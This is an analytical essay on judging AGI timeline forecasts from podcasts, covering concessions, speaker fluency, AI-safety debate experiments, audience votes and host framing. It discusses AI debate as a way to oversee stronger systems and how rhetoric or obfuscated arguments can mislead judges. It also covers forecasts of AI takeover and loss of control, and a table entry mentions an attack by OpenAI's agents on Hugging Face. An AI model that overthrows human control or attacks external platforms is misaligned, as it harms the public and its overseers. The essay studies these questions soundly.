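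The summary doesn't specify how often the robots have to succeed, or in whose home. International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026) gives some idea of the starting point. It reported Spirit AI's claim from September 2026 that its robots managed simple tasks 90% of the time in structured living rooms. If folding one garment counts as one task, such a robot would fail on two items in a basket of 20 on average, and would fold the whole basket without a mistake about one time in eight. A video of a good run would look like success, but a family that owned the robot might not consider it successful.

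The summary's forecast for superintelligence is stronger than what Kokotajlo said at the start of the episode. He said AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Since he expects superintelligence to come after that automation, the chance of it arriving by the end of the year must be lower, and may well be below half. A company might also have a superintelligent system in December 2027 without telling anyone until later.

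The table gives one possible test for each forecast. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the speakers could have agreed on others in a few minutes.

| Forecast for 2027 | A test an outsider could run |
|---|---|
| AI beats any game on Steam | Testers pick 100 single-player games at random from those that have an ending and are newer than the model's training data. One model finishes at least 95 of them. It gets only picture and sound, plays in real time without a walkthrough, and takes at most three times as long as a typical player. |
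| Robots fold laundry at about human speed | In ten homes new to the robot, it folds an unsorted basket of 20 items without human help. It takes at most one and a half times as long as the resident and leaves no more than one item to redo. It then passes similar tests on four other chores that the testers chose beforehand. |
| Superintelligence | One AI system that exists by 31 December 2027 beats the best available specialists in at least 18 of 20 fields. Testers choose the fields beforehand and include several where no computer can check the answer. Judges don't know whose work they are grading. Testing may continue until mid-2028. |

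Only the last of these would do much to show which of the two men is right. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 presumably also expects AI to handle video games and laundry, so success at those tasks would be little evidence for one forecast over the other.

Success at the games wouldn't change Erdil's own view much either. He once said that skill at Pokémon might change his mind. He now expects far more than that within a year, yet his median for full automation is still 2040. If he gives the Steam forecast an 80% chance, then seeing it come true can multiply his probability for any other claim by at most 1.25, while seeing it fail could multiply it by as much as five. A host who wants to know what would change a guest's mind should therefore ask about something the guest doesn't expect to happen.

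### Four kinds of concession

Guests back down in different ways, and some of these give very little evidence about the forecast, though listeners tend to count a concession as a point for the host.

A guest may *retract a fact*. Lifland guessed that AI could do tasks of about 10 hours, and he immediately accepted a correction from Filan, who worked at METR when they recorded the interview and said the latest figure was 14. The correction is about half a doubling, so at four months per doubling it would move a forecast by about two months. Filan also pointed out a flaw in the measure. METR bases a task's length on how long it takes the people who manage to do it. If one person in 10,000 could do a task in an hour and an AI could do it 30% of the time, the AI would score below one hour despite being far better at the task than nearly everyone. Lifland agreed, but they didn't work out how this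 would affect his dates.

A guest may *narrow the scope* of a claim, but a listener has to check what the guest said earlier before counting this as a concession. In November 2026, Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead in a couple of years. He claimed that, unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies down, people will probably lose control and AIs with the wrong goals will be in charge by then. Kokotajlo was correcting Patel's version of his view, although adding a condition and replacing death with loss of control can sound like a retreat. The 2025 scenario already had AI waiting until 2030 to kill people, long after it had become superintelligent.

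A guest may also move *from "will" to "probably"*. Patel quoted Anthropic's forecast that by late 2026 or early 2027 it would have systems that matched Nobel Prize winners in intellect and could do digital work the way people do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center". He told Patel the date was a hunch and he wouldn't be surprised if it was off by a year or two.

This concession was useful because he had just attached numbers to it. He gave roughly even odds that the AI would arrive within three years, and 95% to 99% within ten. That leaves 45% to 49% of his probability between early 2029 and early 2036. Yet minutes later he said he had very high conviction that it would come within a few years, and that the technical side "won't be off by much". Those statements are hard to reconcile, because somebody who sees a nearly even chance of waiting three to ten years should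 not be confident of being only slightly wrong. Patel did not pursue this, perhaps because he was already turning to a different inconsistency.

That was a possible conflict between words and conduct, which is the most tempting kind of concession to look for because talking costs very little compared with building data centres.

### Why doesn't Anthropic buy more computing power?

Patel argued to Amodei that an AI able to do everything a Nobel laureate can would be worth trillions of dollars, and that a company expecting one so soon should want the biggest data centre it could get. Yet Amodei had recently emphasised that Anthropic was more responsible than its competitors in buying computing power. Patel thought such caution made sense for someone with longer timelines.

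Amodei answered that "it actually all fits together". He was confident about the technology but less so about how soon customers would pay for it. The trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after the AI did, or conceivably five. But a company has to order a data centre a year or two in advance. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If the company committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, however, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) led its report of the interview with this risk.

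Patel objected that if businesses were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei asked how much more a company would gain from $1 trillion of computing a year than from $300 billion. Patel said it would gain a lot if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei granted there would be some gain, but said a company that was wrong by a single year would destroy itself. He added that no company could buy $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027 anyway, because the world could not produce it.

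He then argued that the industry as a whole was behaving as his forecast implied. He said it was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that every year, which would give about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, he put the cost at multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. His figures give $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029, so only 2029 clearly fits. When Patel did the same calculation for Anthropic alone and got about $100 billion a year, Amodei said the numbers were too small but would not give exact ones.

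Amodei never admitted a conflict, and he didn't need to. Suppose an enormous chip order would bring a company a large profit if revenue arrived on schedule and bankrupt it otherwise, and bankruptcy would cost three times as much as the profit. The order makes sense only if the chance of revenue arriving on schedule is above 75%. Amodei gave only about even odds that the technology would exist within three years and expected the revenue to come later, so he should have declined such an order even if he was sincere about his forecast.

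Amodei's caution is strong evidence that he didn't think trillions in revenue were almost certain to arrive in 2027. But Patel was asking whether he privately expected to wait much longer than he said. The purchases reveal little about that, since a chief executive who expected to wait ten years would also have turned down the trillion-dollar order. To tell the difference, a host would need to find a decision that someone expecting AGI in two years would make and someone expecting it in ten would not. The amount of computing Anthropic had ordered for 2028 and 2029 might have reflected such a decision, but Amodei didn't disclose it.

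The argument still produced a useful prediction. When Patel suggested that Amodei's outlook was compatible with being ten years away from trillions of dollars of value, Amodei said that this was not his view and that it was hard to see how there would not be trillions in revenue before 2030. He also described the slowest path he found plausible, with the geniuses arriving in 2028, revenue in the low hundreds of billions that year, and trillions two years later. A host would still have to ask whose revenue counts and whether "trillions" means at least two trillion. Company accounts could settle the rest, though they could not show what Amodei privately believes.

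### Do people back down only when they are wrong?

Listeners may assume that a guest who concedes a point under questioning was wrong about it. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption with witnesses to staged crimes, where the experimenters know the right answers.

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), 22 students watched a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others watched in pairs and then discussed it, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions, and remembered it less accurately as a result. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students, having been told that it would help the client if they changed four particular points. Of the students, 73% changed at least one point and 14% changed three, but none changed all four. Accuracy fell by 26%. The students abandoned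 correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and after cross-examination those who had watched alone were no more accurate than the pairs.

Twenty-two students is a small sample, and a larger online experiment gives a better idea of what a changed answer is worth. In that experiment, 151 people watched a sequence of pictures of a woman stealing things from a university department and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Three to five days later they answered again, but this time most of the questions were in the style of a cross-examination. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, so a changed answer was more likely to have been wrong than an unchanged one. But because about 77% of their original answers were right, they abandoned 724 right answers and 369 wrong ones.

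Before the second round, an answer had a 77% chance of being right. The chance that the original answer was right was 83% if the witness stuck to it and 66% if the witness changed it, so somebody who treated every change as an exposed mistake would have been wrong about two times in three.

The form of the question mattered more than the pressure. People did worst on questions such as "Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?", which also took them much longer to answer. Leading questions did no significant harm. In a follow-up with 352 people, accuracy was higher on leading questions than on plain ones, even though the leading questions always suggested a wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with the trainee barrister's success, but a live barrister, unlike a web page, can keep pressing a point. Still, the results suggest that convoluted questions are a greater risk for hosts than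 leading ones.

These results don't transfer neatly to forecasters. A witness may remember the colour of the lockers, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Podcast guests have usually defended their views many times, and few hosts want to discredit them. Witnesses were also mostly right at the start, which is probably not true of people who name a year for AGI. If only 30% of a group's claims were right, and the group dropped right and wrong claims at the same rates as the witnesses did, about four in five of the dropped claims would be wrong. How much a concession counts against a claim therefore depends on how believable the claim was beforehand.

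A true concession may not help the audience much either. In another experiment, most witnesses admitted under cross-examination that feedback they received after identifying a suspect might have influenced some or all of what they recalled. A good lawyer would want that admission, but people who watched the cross-examination were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, cross-examination protects against mistakes only if the lawyer knows what makes eyewitnesses unreliable, and the jurors know it too and can apply it to the case. Filan clearly met the first condition when he questioned Lifland about METR's measure, but a listener who had never heard of the measure would have struggled to tell which of Lifland's admissions mattered.

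Preparation helps the person answering. When a practising barrister cross-examined 60 mock witnesses in a practice courtroom, those who had read a booklet about the process beforehand gave more correct answers and made fewer errors. Forecasters can also be caught unprepared. In June 2026 Kokotajlo remarked that he had given an interviewer a poor answer about how he makes forecasts, and he wrote a better one afterwards. Anyone judging his method by the recording would mostly have been judging how well he could describe it on the spot. A host could send the main questions in advance and keep the follow-ups back, so that guests can prepare but may still voice some unrehearsed doubts.

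## Do listeners learn who is right, or who speaks better?

Kokotajlo's poor answer about his own method also left his listeners unsure how to judge it, because few of them know enough about AI to tell a bad method from a bad explanation. They have to rely partly on how clear and confident a guest sounds. Psychologists have studied how much such impressions mislead an audience. More recently, AI researchers have tested whether people who lack the facts judge better after hearing two experts argue opposite sides.

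### Fluency and confidence

Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* recounts how, in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, called him Dr Fox and invented an impressive biography for him. They wanted to know whether an impressive enough lecture could make experienced students feel they had learned something even if its content was meaningless. The actor lectured on game theory in medical education, a subject he knew nothing about, to a total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. He contradicted himself, used meaningless words and told irrelevant jokes, then took questions. In a questionnaire afterwards, the listeners rated the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

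Later work weakens the lesson usually drawn from this famous study. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* reports that new students who watched the original video also enjoyed it, but did not believe they had learned something. Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reproduces the abstract of another experiment, in which 207 students watched lectures that varied in liveliness and content. Lively delivery improved their test scores, but their ratings reflected how much content a lecture had only when the delivery was dull. If podcast listeners are similar, they will find it harder to notice that an argument has little content when the speaker is good.

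Shana Carpenter and colleagues isolated the effect of fluency in 2013, using a very short video of a science lecture. Students rated a fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective than a fumbling one. According to Times Higher Education's *Great lecture*, those who saw the fluent version barely outperformed the others on a test and were disappointed with their scores. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) suggested that a longer lecture might give a different result, and to some extent it did. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture. Students again preferred the fluent instructor, but overall they were no more confident that they had learned the material. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness,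 Carpenter and colleagues, did find that students were more confident in their learning after a fluent lecture. So fluency fairly reliably improves people's opinion of the speaker, and sometimes also inflates their sense of how much they have learned.

Sounding confident has a similar effect, at least until listeners find out whether the speaker was right. In the experiments in *Cheap talk and credibility*, accurate advisers gained from showing confidence, while people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident but wrong. When feedback was unavailable or expensive, however, people trusted confident advisers and were less likely to check their advice. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) likewise found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. A guest who confidently but wrongly predicts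 AGI in 2040 can therefore keep the extra credibility for well over a decade before anyone discovers the error.

Trusting a confident speaker can be reasonable. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) gave only one member of each pair good information and asked the two to identify a target together. Both partners had the same interests, and the informed one tended to be more confident and more persuasive. Podcast guests often know more than their listeners, but they may also have a book or a company to promote. Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a guest's confidence may reflect temperament more than private information.

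Some listeners give forecasters credit for admitting doubt. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective people judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala made the well-known claim in 2010, based on experiments with restaurant reviews, that experts persuade better by expressing uncertainty. But when other researchers repeated one of those experiments with 1,018 people, the effect disappeared, and experts who expressed certainty had a small advantage.

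According to *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (2024), people sound more confident when their pitch falls at the end of a sentence, which can make them more persuasive. Readers of a transcript avoid this influence, but they still see the speaker's confident wording.

### One expert or two?

None of those studies gave the speaker an opponent. AI safety researchers have studied debates between opponents because they want to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One proposal is to have two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges.

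*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea mainly with human experts. The researchers recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as both experts and judges. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the experts had read. In a debate, one expert argued for each answer. In a consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Experts could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

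Judges chose correctly in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

A consultancy resembles a podcast episode with one guest, and a debate resembles an episode with two. But these judges started with no opinion, unlike most people who listen to podcasts about AI. In two later experiments, the judges already had opinions and the experts were AI systems. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half of them sceptical of the mainstream view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in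 *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know much about.

| Experiment | Correct before and after one advocate | Correct before and after two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: unread stories | about 50%, then 74% | about 50%, then 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 claims | 61%, then 60% | 63%, then 70% |
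| Carro and colleagues: little-known developments | 51%, then 49% | 41%, then 58% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but in the third, people were still not much more accurate than chance. A single advocate helped only when the judges knew nothing about the story and could see real quotations from it.

A larger experiment with human persuaders shows why a single advocate may teach people so little. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer quiz questions, some of which were forecasts. People working alone got 70.2% right. They got 78.0% right when a human persuader argued for the right answer and 62.4% when the persuader argued for the wrong one. The gain and the loss were both 7.8 percentage points, so a persuader who was wrong half the time left people's average accuracy unchanged.

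Podcast guests name dates decades apart, so many of them must be wrong, even though they aren't assigned the wrong answer half the time. A listener who hears only one guest has little way to tell whether that guest is wrong, and may also become overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so those who heard one adviser would have scored better by always saying 50%.

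*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. In a debate, extra skill should also help the honest side. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that their judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A podcast listener who stops after the opening statements also misses the rebuttals.

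### Does an opponent neutralise rhetoric?

Listeners' judgements of who is right depend partly on how the debaters speak. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to influence how later arguments were received. The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. Only 30% of judges identified which side had used a trick. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

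The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 63% of the time when right and 59% when wrong. There were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order, so some of this effect may have come from which suspects looked guilty. If the order did cause it, a host who chooses who opens a debate also influences who seems to win.

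Judges who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. Telling people to focus on evidence might not make them more accurate, because better judges may do so anyway. But a listener to a timelines debate can still note which claims somebody could check, such as how long a task an AI can complete, and give less weight to claims about what feels plausible.

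### What a debate about timelines lacks

In all these experiments the judges chose between two answers, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the one known to be right. If one guest says 2028 and another says 2045, both may be wrong, and no expert can quote a passage that gives the date. A guest can cite a benchmark result accurately, but his opponent will usually accept the result and dispute what it implies, as Barnett did with Erdil's examples of AI failures.

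Listeners also don't get prompt feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it disagreed with every student's original answer. When students had received the correct answers along the way, the reliable adviser persuaded over 95% of them and the unreliable one 61%. Without those answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. The adviser's earlier errors made almost no difference because the students didn't know about them. A podcast guest's old forecasts can serve as feedback, but only if someone checks them.

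Being right did help advisers in another of these experiments, where the advisers were human. They changed someone's mind 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% of the time when they argued for the wrong one. These listeners started out about 90% confident in their own answer. On questions where people had little confidence, the AI advisers were no more persuasive when they were right. Listeners probably need to know something about a subject before being right gives an adviser any advantage.

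That advantage may shrink when advisers believe what they argue. The researchers assigned positions at random, so some advisers defended their own answer and others argued against it. Advisers who defended their own answer persuaded 56% of people when it was right and 43% when it was wrong. Those who argued against their own answer persuaded 74% when the position they defended was right and 26% when it was wrong. The samples were small and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance, but it is plausible that people find it harder to defend an answer they know is wrong than one they believe. Most podcast guests presumably believe their forecasts, so listeners can't count on the wrong ones sounding insincere.

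### When an argument is too long to check

A debate works by giving each side a reason to find the other's mistakes, so it fails if nobody can find them. Suppose a speaker argues for a date in 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the listener has time to check five. The chance that those five include the mistake is 5%. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but have no better idea where the mistake is. If neither of them finds it, the listener can't tell the argument from a correct one of the same length, because the opponent can say only that something in it must be wrong.

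If the judge accepts any argument that nobody refutes, dishonest speakers can win by making their arguments long, but if the judge rejects everything that takes too long to check, honest speakers with complicated evidence will lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It can also arise without dishonesty, because a forecaster can overlook an error in a model with dozens of assumptions.

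*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy in which one side, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other side, the estimator, gives each of these a probability. The argument has to be *stable*, which roughly means that small errors in those probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An honest prover will always win if it can find one stable way to break the claim into solvable problems. The procedure rejects unstable arguments, even those with true conclusions, because it cannot tell which of their conclusions are true.

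Many arguments about timelines would fail this test. The *AI 2027* team's forecast, for example, depends heavily on Lifland's mostly intuitive estimate of how quickly doublings of task length get easier. An opponent can undermine such an argument without finding an error in it, by showing that a small change in a number nobody can measure precisely moves the date by decades. The forecast may still be right, but the listener has no reason to find the argument for it convincing.

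### What did the Munk Debate vote measure?

Some debates publish the results of an audience vote. In Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The motion included no date, so the vote did not directly measure views on timelines, but it is a rare public measurement of how a debate about AI affected its audience.

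*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as 3% against the motion and declares its opponents the winners. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported a 4% swing. On the official figure, 64% of the audience still agreed with the motion after the debate.

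Munk Debates (2023) announced in a notice that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. In an audience of 1,000, the same swing could result from 30 people moving from agreeing to disagreeing, or from 200 moving that way and 170 the other way. The final result of about 64% to 36% could even have occurred without anyone changing their mind, if one in eight of those who agreed had left before the second vote and everyone else had stayed and voted as before.

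The scoring also favours whichever side starts with fewer supporters, because it has more people to convert. Suppose each side persuaded 9% of the people who began by disagreeing with it. The opponents of the motion would gain about six points (9% of 67), and its supporters would gain about three (9% of 33). The motion would lose a net three points, the same as the official result, although both sides were equally persuasive. About 9% of the audience would have changed their minds, three times the share reported in the notice.

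To learn more, the organisers would have to link each person's two votes and publish how many people switched in each direction. Those counts would still measure persuasion. The final majority might be slightly better evidence of who is right. Carro and colleagues found that when small groups voted after a debate without discussing it, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43% before the debate. But they assigned people to topics, whereas people choose to attend a debate about AI and may already lean one way.

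### How far should a listener move?

Suppose that when two people debate timelines, the one who is right seems to win 60% of the time. A listener is sure that one of them is right but has no idea which. In 100 such debates, the first speaker is right in 50 and seems to win 30 of those. The first speaker also seems to win 20 of the 50 debates in which the second speaker is right. So the first speaker is right in 30 of the 50 debates they seem to win, and a listener who sees them win should raise their confidence that the first speaker is right from 50% to 60%.

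This is an application of Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

P(right, given a win) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Odds are easier to use for a listener who already leans toward one speaker. A win multiplies the odds that the winner is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Someone who was 80% sure that the second speaker was right, which is odds of 4 to 1, should still be about 73% sure after watching him lose.

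The listener's view should shift even less if both speakers may be wrong. Suppose each speaker has a 40% chance of being right, there is a 20% chance that neither is, and in that case each is equally likely to seem to win. The apparent winner's chance of being right then rises from 40% to 48%, and the chance that both are wrong stays at 20%.

The effect on the forecast is smaller still. Suppose the clear winner of a debate gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and the loser gives it 10%. A listener who trusted them equally would put the chance at 35%. If an hour or more of debate leads the listener to give the winner's forecast 60% of the weight and the loser's 40%, that estimate rises to 40%, a change of five percentage points.

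Nobody has measured the true figure for debates about timelines, and 60% may be too high. Judges were right 84% of the time when experts could quote from a story and 58% of the time on little-known developments. In the detective debates, they were right only about 52% of the time, if the two speaking orders were about equally common. Advisers arguing for an answer they believed persuaded 56% of people when they were right and 43% when they were wrong, so someone who changed their mind after hearing an adviser had about a 57% chance of having heard the right answer.

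A listener can learn more from several debates, but only if they are independent. If a speaker wins three independent debates, each with the same 60% reliability, the odds that he is right rise to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, a 77% chance. Three debates between the same two people provide much weaker evidence if one of them wins each time because he is the better speaker. Hearing different people defend each forecast would be more informative.

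## How do the host's framing and choice of guests shape what is heard?

Listeners who want to hear several people defend each forecast depend on hosts to invite them. Hosts also choose the questions, and their titles and summaries reach people who never play the recording. Many podcasts publish transcripts, so readers can compare what a guest said with how the host presented it.

### Who has to justify himself?

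Patel began his November 2026 episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil by saying he wouldn't exactly call it a debate, although he had put "debate" in the title. He told them that he and his previous guest, Paul Christiano, had already explained why "extreme superintelligence" could come soon, then asked Erdil why he thought it was unlikely. This made an early arrival the starting point and left Erdil to argue against it.

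Erdil had a lot to answer in a short time. Two weeks earlier, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had argued that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly within a year. Patel's recording of that essay lasts 44 minutes, and Christiano's episode lasts 99, though much of it is about other things. Erdil replied in a chapter lasting four and a half minutes, which he shared with Kokotajlo.

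Patel then asked Kokotajlo to defend his own number, so both guests had to give reasons. First speakers seemed to have an advantage in the detective-story debates, and if that carries over to podcasts, speaking first may have helped Erdil.

Patel's description of the two men was less fair. He said their disagreements led Kokotajlo to believe that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, and Erdil to believe that this "will not happen". Kokotajlo corrected the description of his view when his turn came, but Erdil did not. In his first answer, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of runaway AI progress within three years, so he probably doesn't rule out disaster altogether.

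### What do titles and summaries leave out?

In his written summary of the episode, Patel put Erdil's figure at "around 20%" and the deadline at "before 2029". Erdil's opening answer was 10% to 20% "over the next three years", which from late November 2026 would run almost to the end of 2029. About 25 of those 36 months fall before 2029, so if Erdil's probability is spread evenly, his range for the shorter period is about 7% to 14%.

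Patel therefore applied the top of Erdil's range to a shorter period, which makes the guests sound closer than they were. Over the same three years, 50% is between two and a half and five times Erdil's figure, but the summary reflects only the smaller ratio. Anyone who tracks forecasters over time could also mistake the slip for a change of mind.

Patel made a bigger slip in April 2025, when Erdil and Besiroglu appeared on the same podcast. Erdil said that AI able to do any remote job would arrive around 2045, 20 years away. Patel then asked why it would take "another 30", and neither guest corrected him. He also titled the first chapter "AGI will take another 3 decades". He may have been remembering the 30 years Erdil had given Barnett the month before. In his introduction, Patel said both guests had "2045+ timelines", although Besiroglu had just taken about five years off Erdil's date.

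Titles have even less room for detail. Patel called the Christiano episode *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*. Christiano's estimate of one in three makes "could" accurate, but a title saying we are probably more than 12 months away would also be accurate, and far fewer people would click on it.

The title also omits Christiano's condition that nobody slows down. He thought it pretty likely that people would need to slow the process in some way. If there were an even chance of a slowdown big enough to rule out superintelligence within the year, his overall estimate would fall to one in six. A hurried reader might also mistake "can overthrow" for "will overthrow". Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

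The alarm came from Christiano himself, who talked about AI that could overthrow the government and argued that even a fair chance of such AI made it urgent to find out how near it was. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the episode gave the guest more of an opportunity than usual to explain his perspective and deliver an urgent message. Christiano had also given three lectures on the subject. Listeners should probably treat the episode as a well-argued case for his view and look elsewhere for the objections.

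### The same guest, asked different questions

Hosts can present the same pair of guests in opposite ways. When Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought together Kokotajlo and Narayanan, the producers said they hoped to find some common ground, without forcing agreement, and to explore points that debate-style media can overlook. Seven months later, Bankless billed a conversation between the same two men as a clash of two visions. Its title presented a choice between runaway superintelligence and normal technology, leaving out other possible futures.

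Two interviews that Kokotajlo gave in 2025 show how much the questions matter. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, spoke to him in May for a New York Times podcast. Douthat asked how Kokotajlo felt from day to day, what people would do without jobs, what the leaders of AI companies really wanted, whether superintelligent AI would be conscious, and how Kokotajlo would tell his children what their adult lives were for. Later that year, Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and asked what had changed his forecast, how to interpret his median, and what evidence he was watching for.

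Listeners to Kokotajlo's interviews with Douthat and Rodriguez could easily come away with different ideas of how sure he was. He gave Douthat no probabilities. He told Rodriguez that 80% or 90% of his probability fell within roughly the next ten years and the rest much later, perhaps after decades in which AI research had stalled. He saw a 30% or 40% chance that the current approach to AI would peter out over the next few years. He was about evenly split on whether progress would first speed up, because AI was helping with the research, or slow down, because companies could no longer increase their spending so fast.

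Near the beginning of the Times interview, he said unprompted that the future was very hard to predict, that *AI 2027* was just one scenario, and that he now guessed 2028. Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilisation, and they moved on. The Times still ran the interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

By the time Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo, his median forecast was 2029. He said the date had changed mainly because his team had improved its model, but he also mentioned two METR studies. One was the work on task length, and the other found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools while believing the tools sped them up. The second study gave him a reason to discount what staff at AI companies had been telling him about how much faster they now worked. He added that it was a hard test for the AI, because the programmers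 knew their large projects well and most had little experience with the tools. Douthat's listeners heard only a date, but Rodriguez's listeners also heard the reasoning behind it, so they could revise the forecast themselves when better studies appeared.

Both hosts doubted that robots would spread as fast as they do in *AI 2027*. Douthat pointed out that a superintelligence would still need land and supply chains, which people control. Guests rarely get a host to give a number, but Kokotajlo asked Douthat how much slower he thought things would go. Douthat bet on five to ten years between an AI working out how best to build a robot plumber and large numbers of factories producing them. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to take much less time.

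Rodriguez returned to the objection several times and learned where Kokotajlo's own number came from. His team started with how fast the United States converted its factories in the Second World War, then guessed that superintelligence would do it about five times faster. He reasoned that if Elon Musk can build up industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Multiplying those two guesses gives a factor of four, and Kokotajlo said there was no actual data.

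Douthat reasonably spent little time on the date because he wanted to test the larger story, regardless of whether it happened in 2027 or 2037. Kokotajlo later said that the political danger would be much the same if transforming the economy took five years instead of one. Listeners may well learn more from Douthat about what is at stake, but Rodriguez is the better choice for the timeline.

### Who gets invited?

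Patel also interviews historians and biographers. The table lists eight guests with whom he discussed AI between September and November 2026. The autumn dates come from the Dwarkesh Podcast listings, and Ajeya Cotra's topics come from the podcast's chapter list. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion in which Patel questioned three researchers together about AI that improves AI. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with a researcher who works on large teams of AI agents.

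| Guest | Employer or role | View |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, 1 September | AI safety researcher | Discussed the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and its implications for self-improving AI |
| Beren Millidge, 11 September | Zyphra | AI might keep mastering tests without learning to cope with the real world, but this is unlikely |
| John Schulman, 11 September | Thinking Machines | New models may go on amazing people and then disappointing them for longer than expected |
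| Charlie O'Neill, 11 September | Baseten | Much depends on how far today's methods are from the best possible ones |
| Noam Brown, 17 September | OpenAI | AI does better on almost any reasoning test when it has longer to think, and using many agents at once extends this |
| Paul Christiano, 16 November | Alignment Research Center; OpenAI board | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down |
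| Daniel Kokotajlo, 27 November | AI Futures Project | Slightly more likely than not that AI research is fully automated in 2027 |
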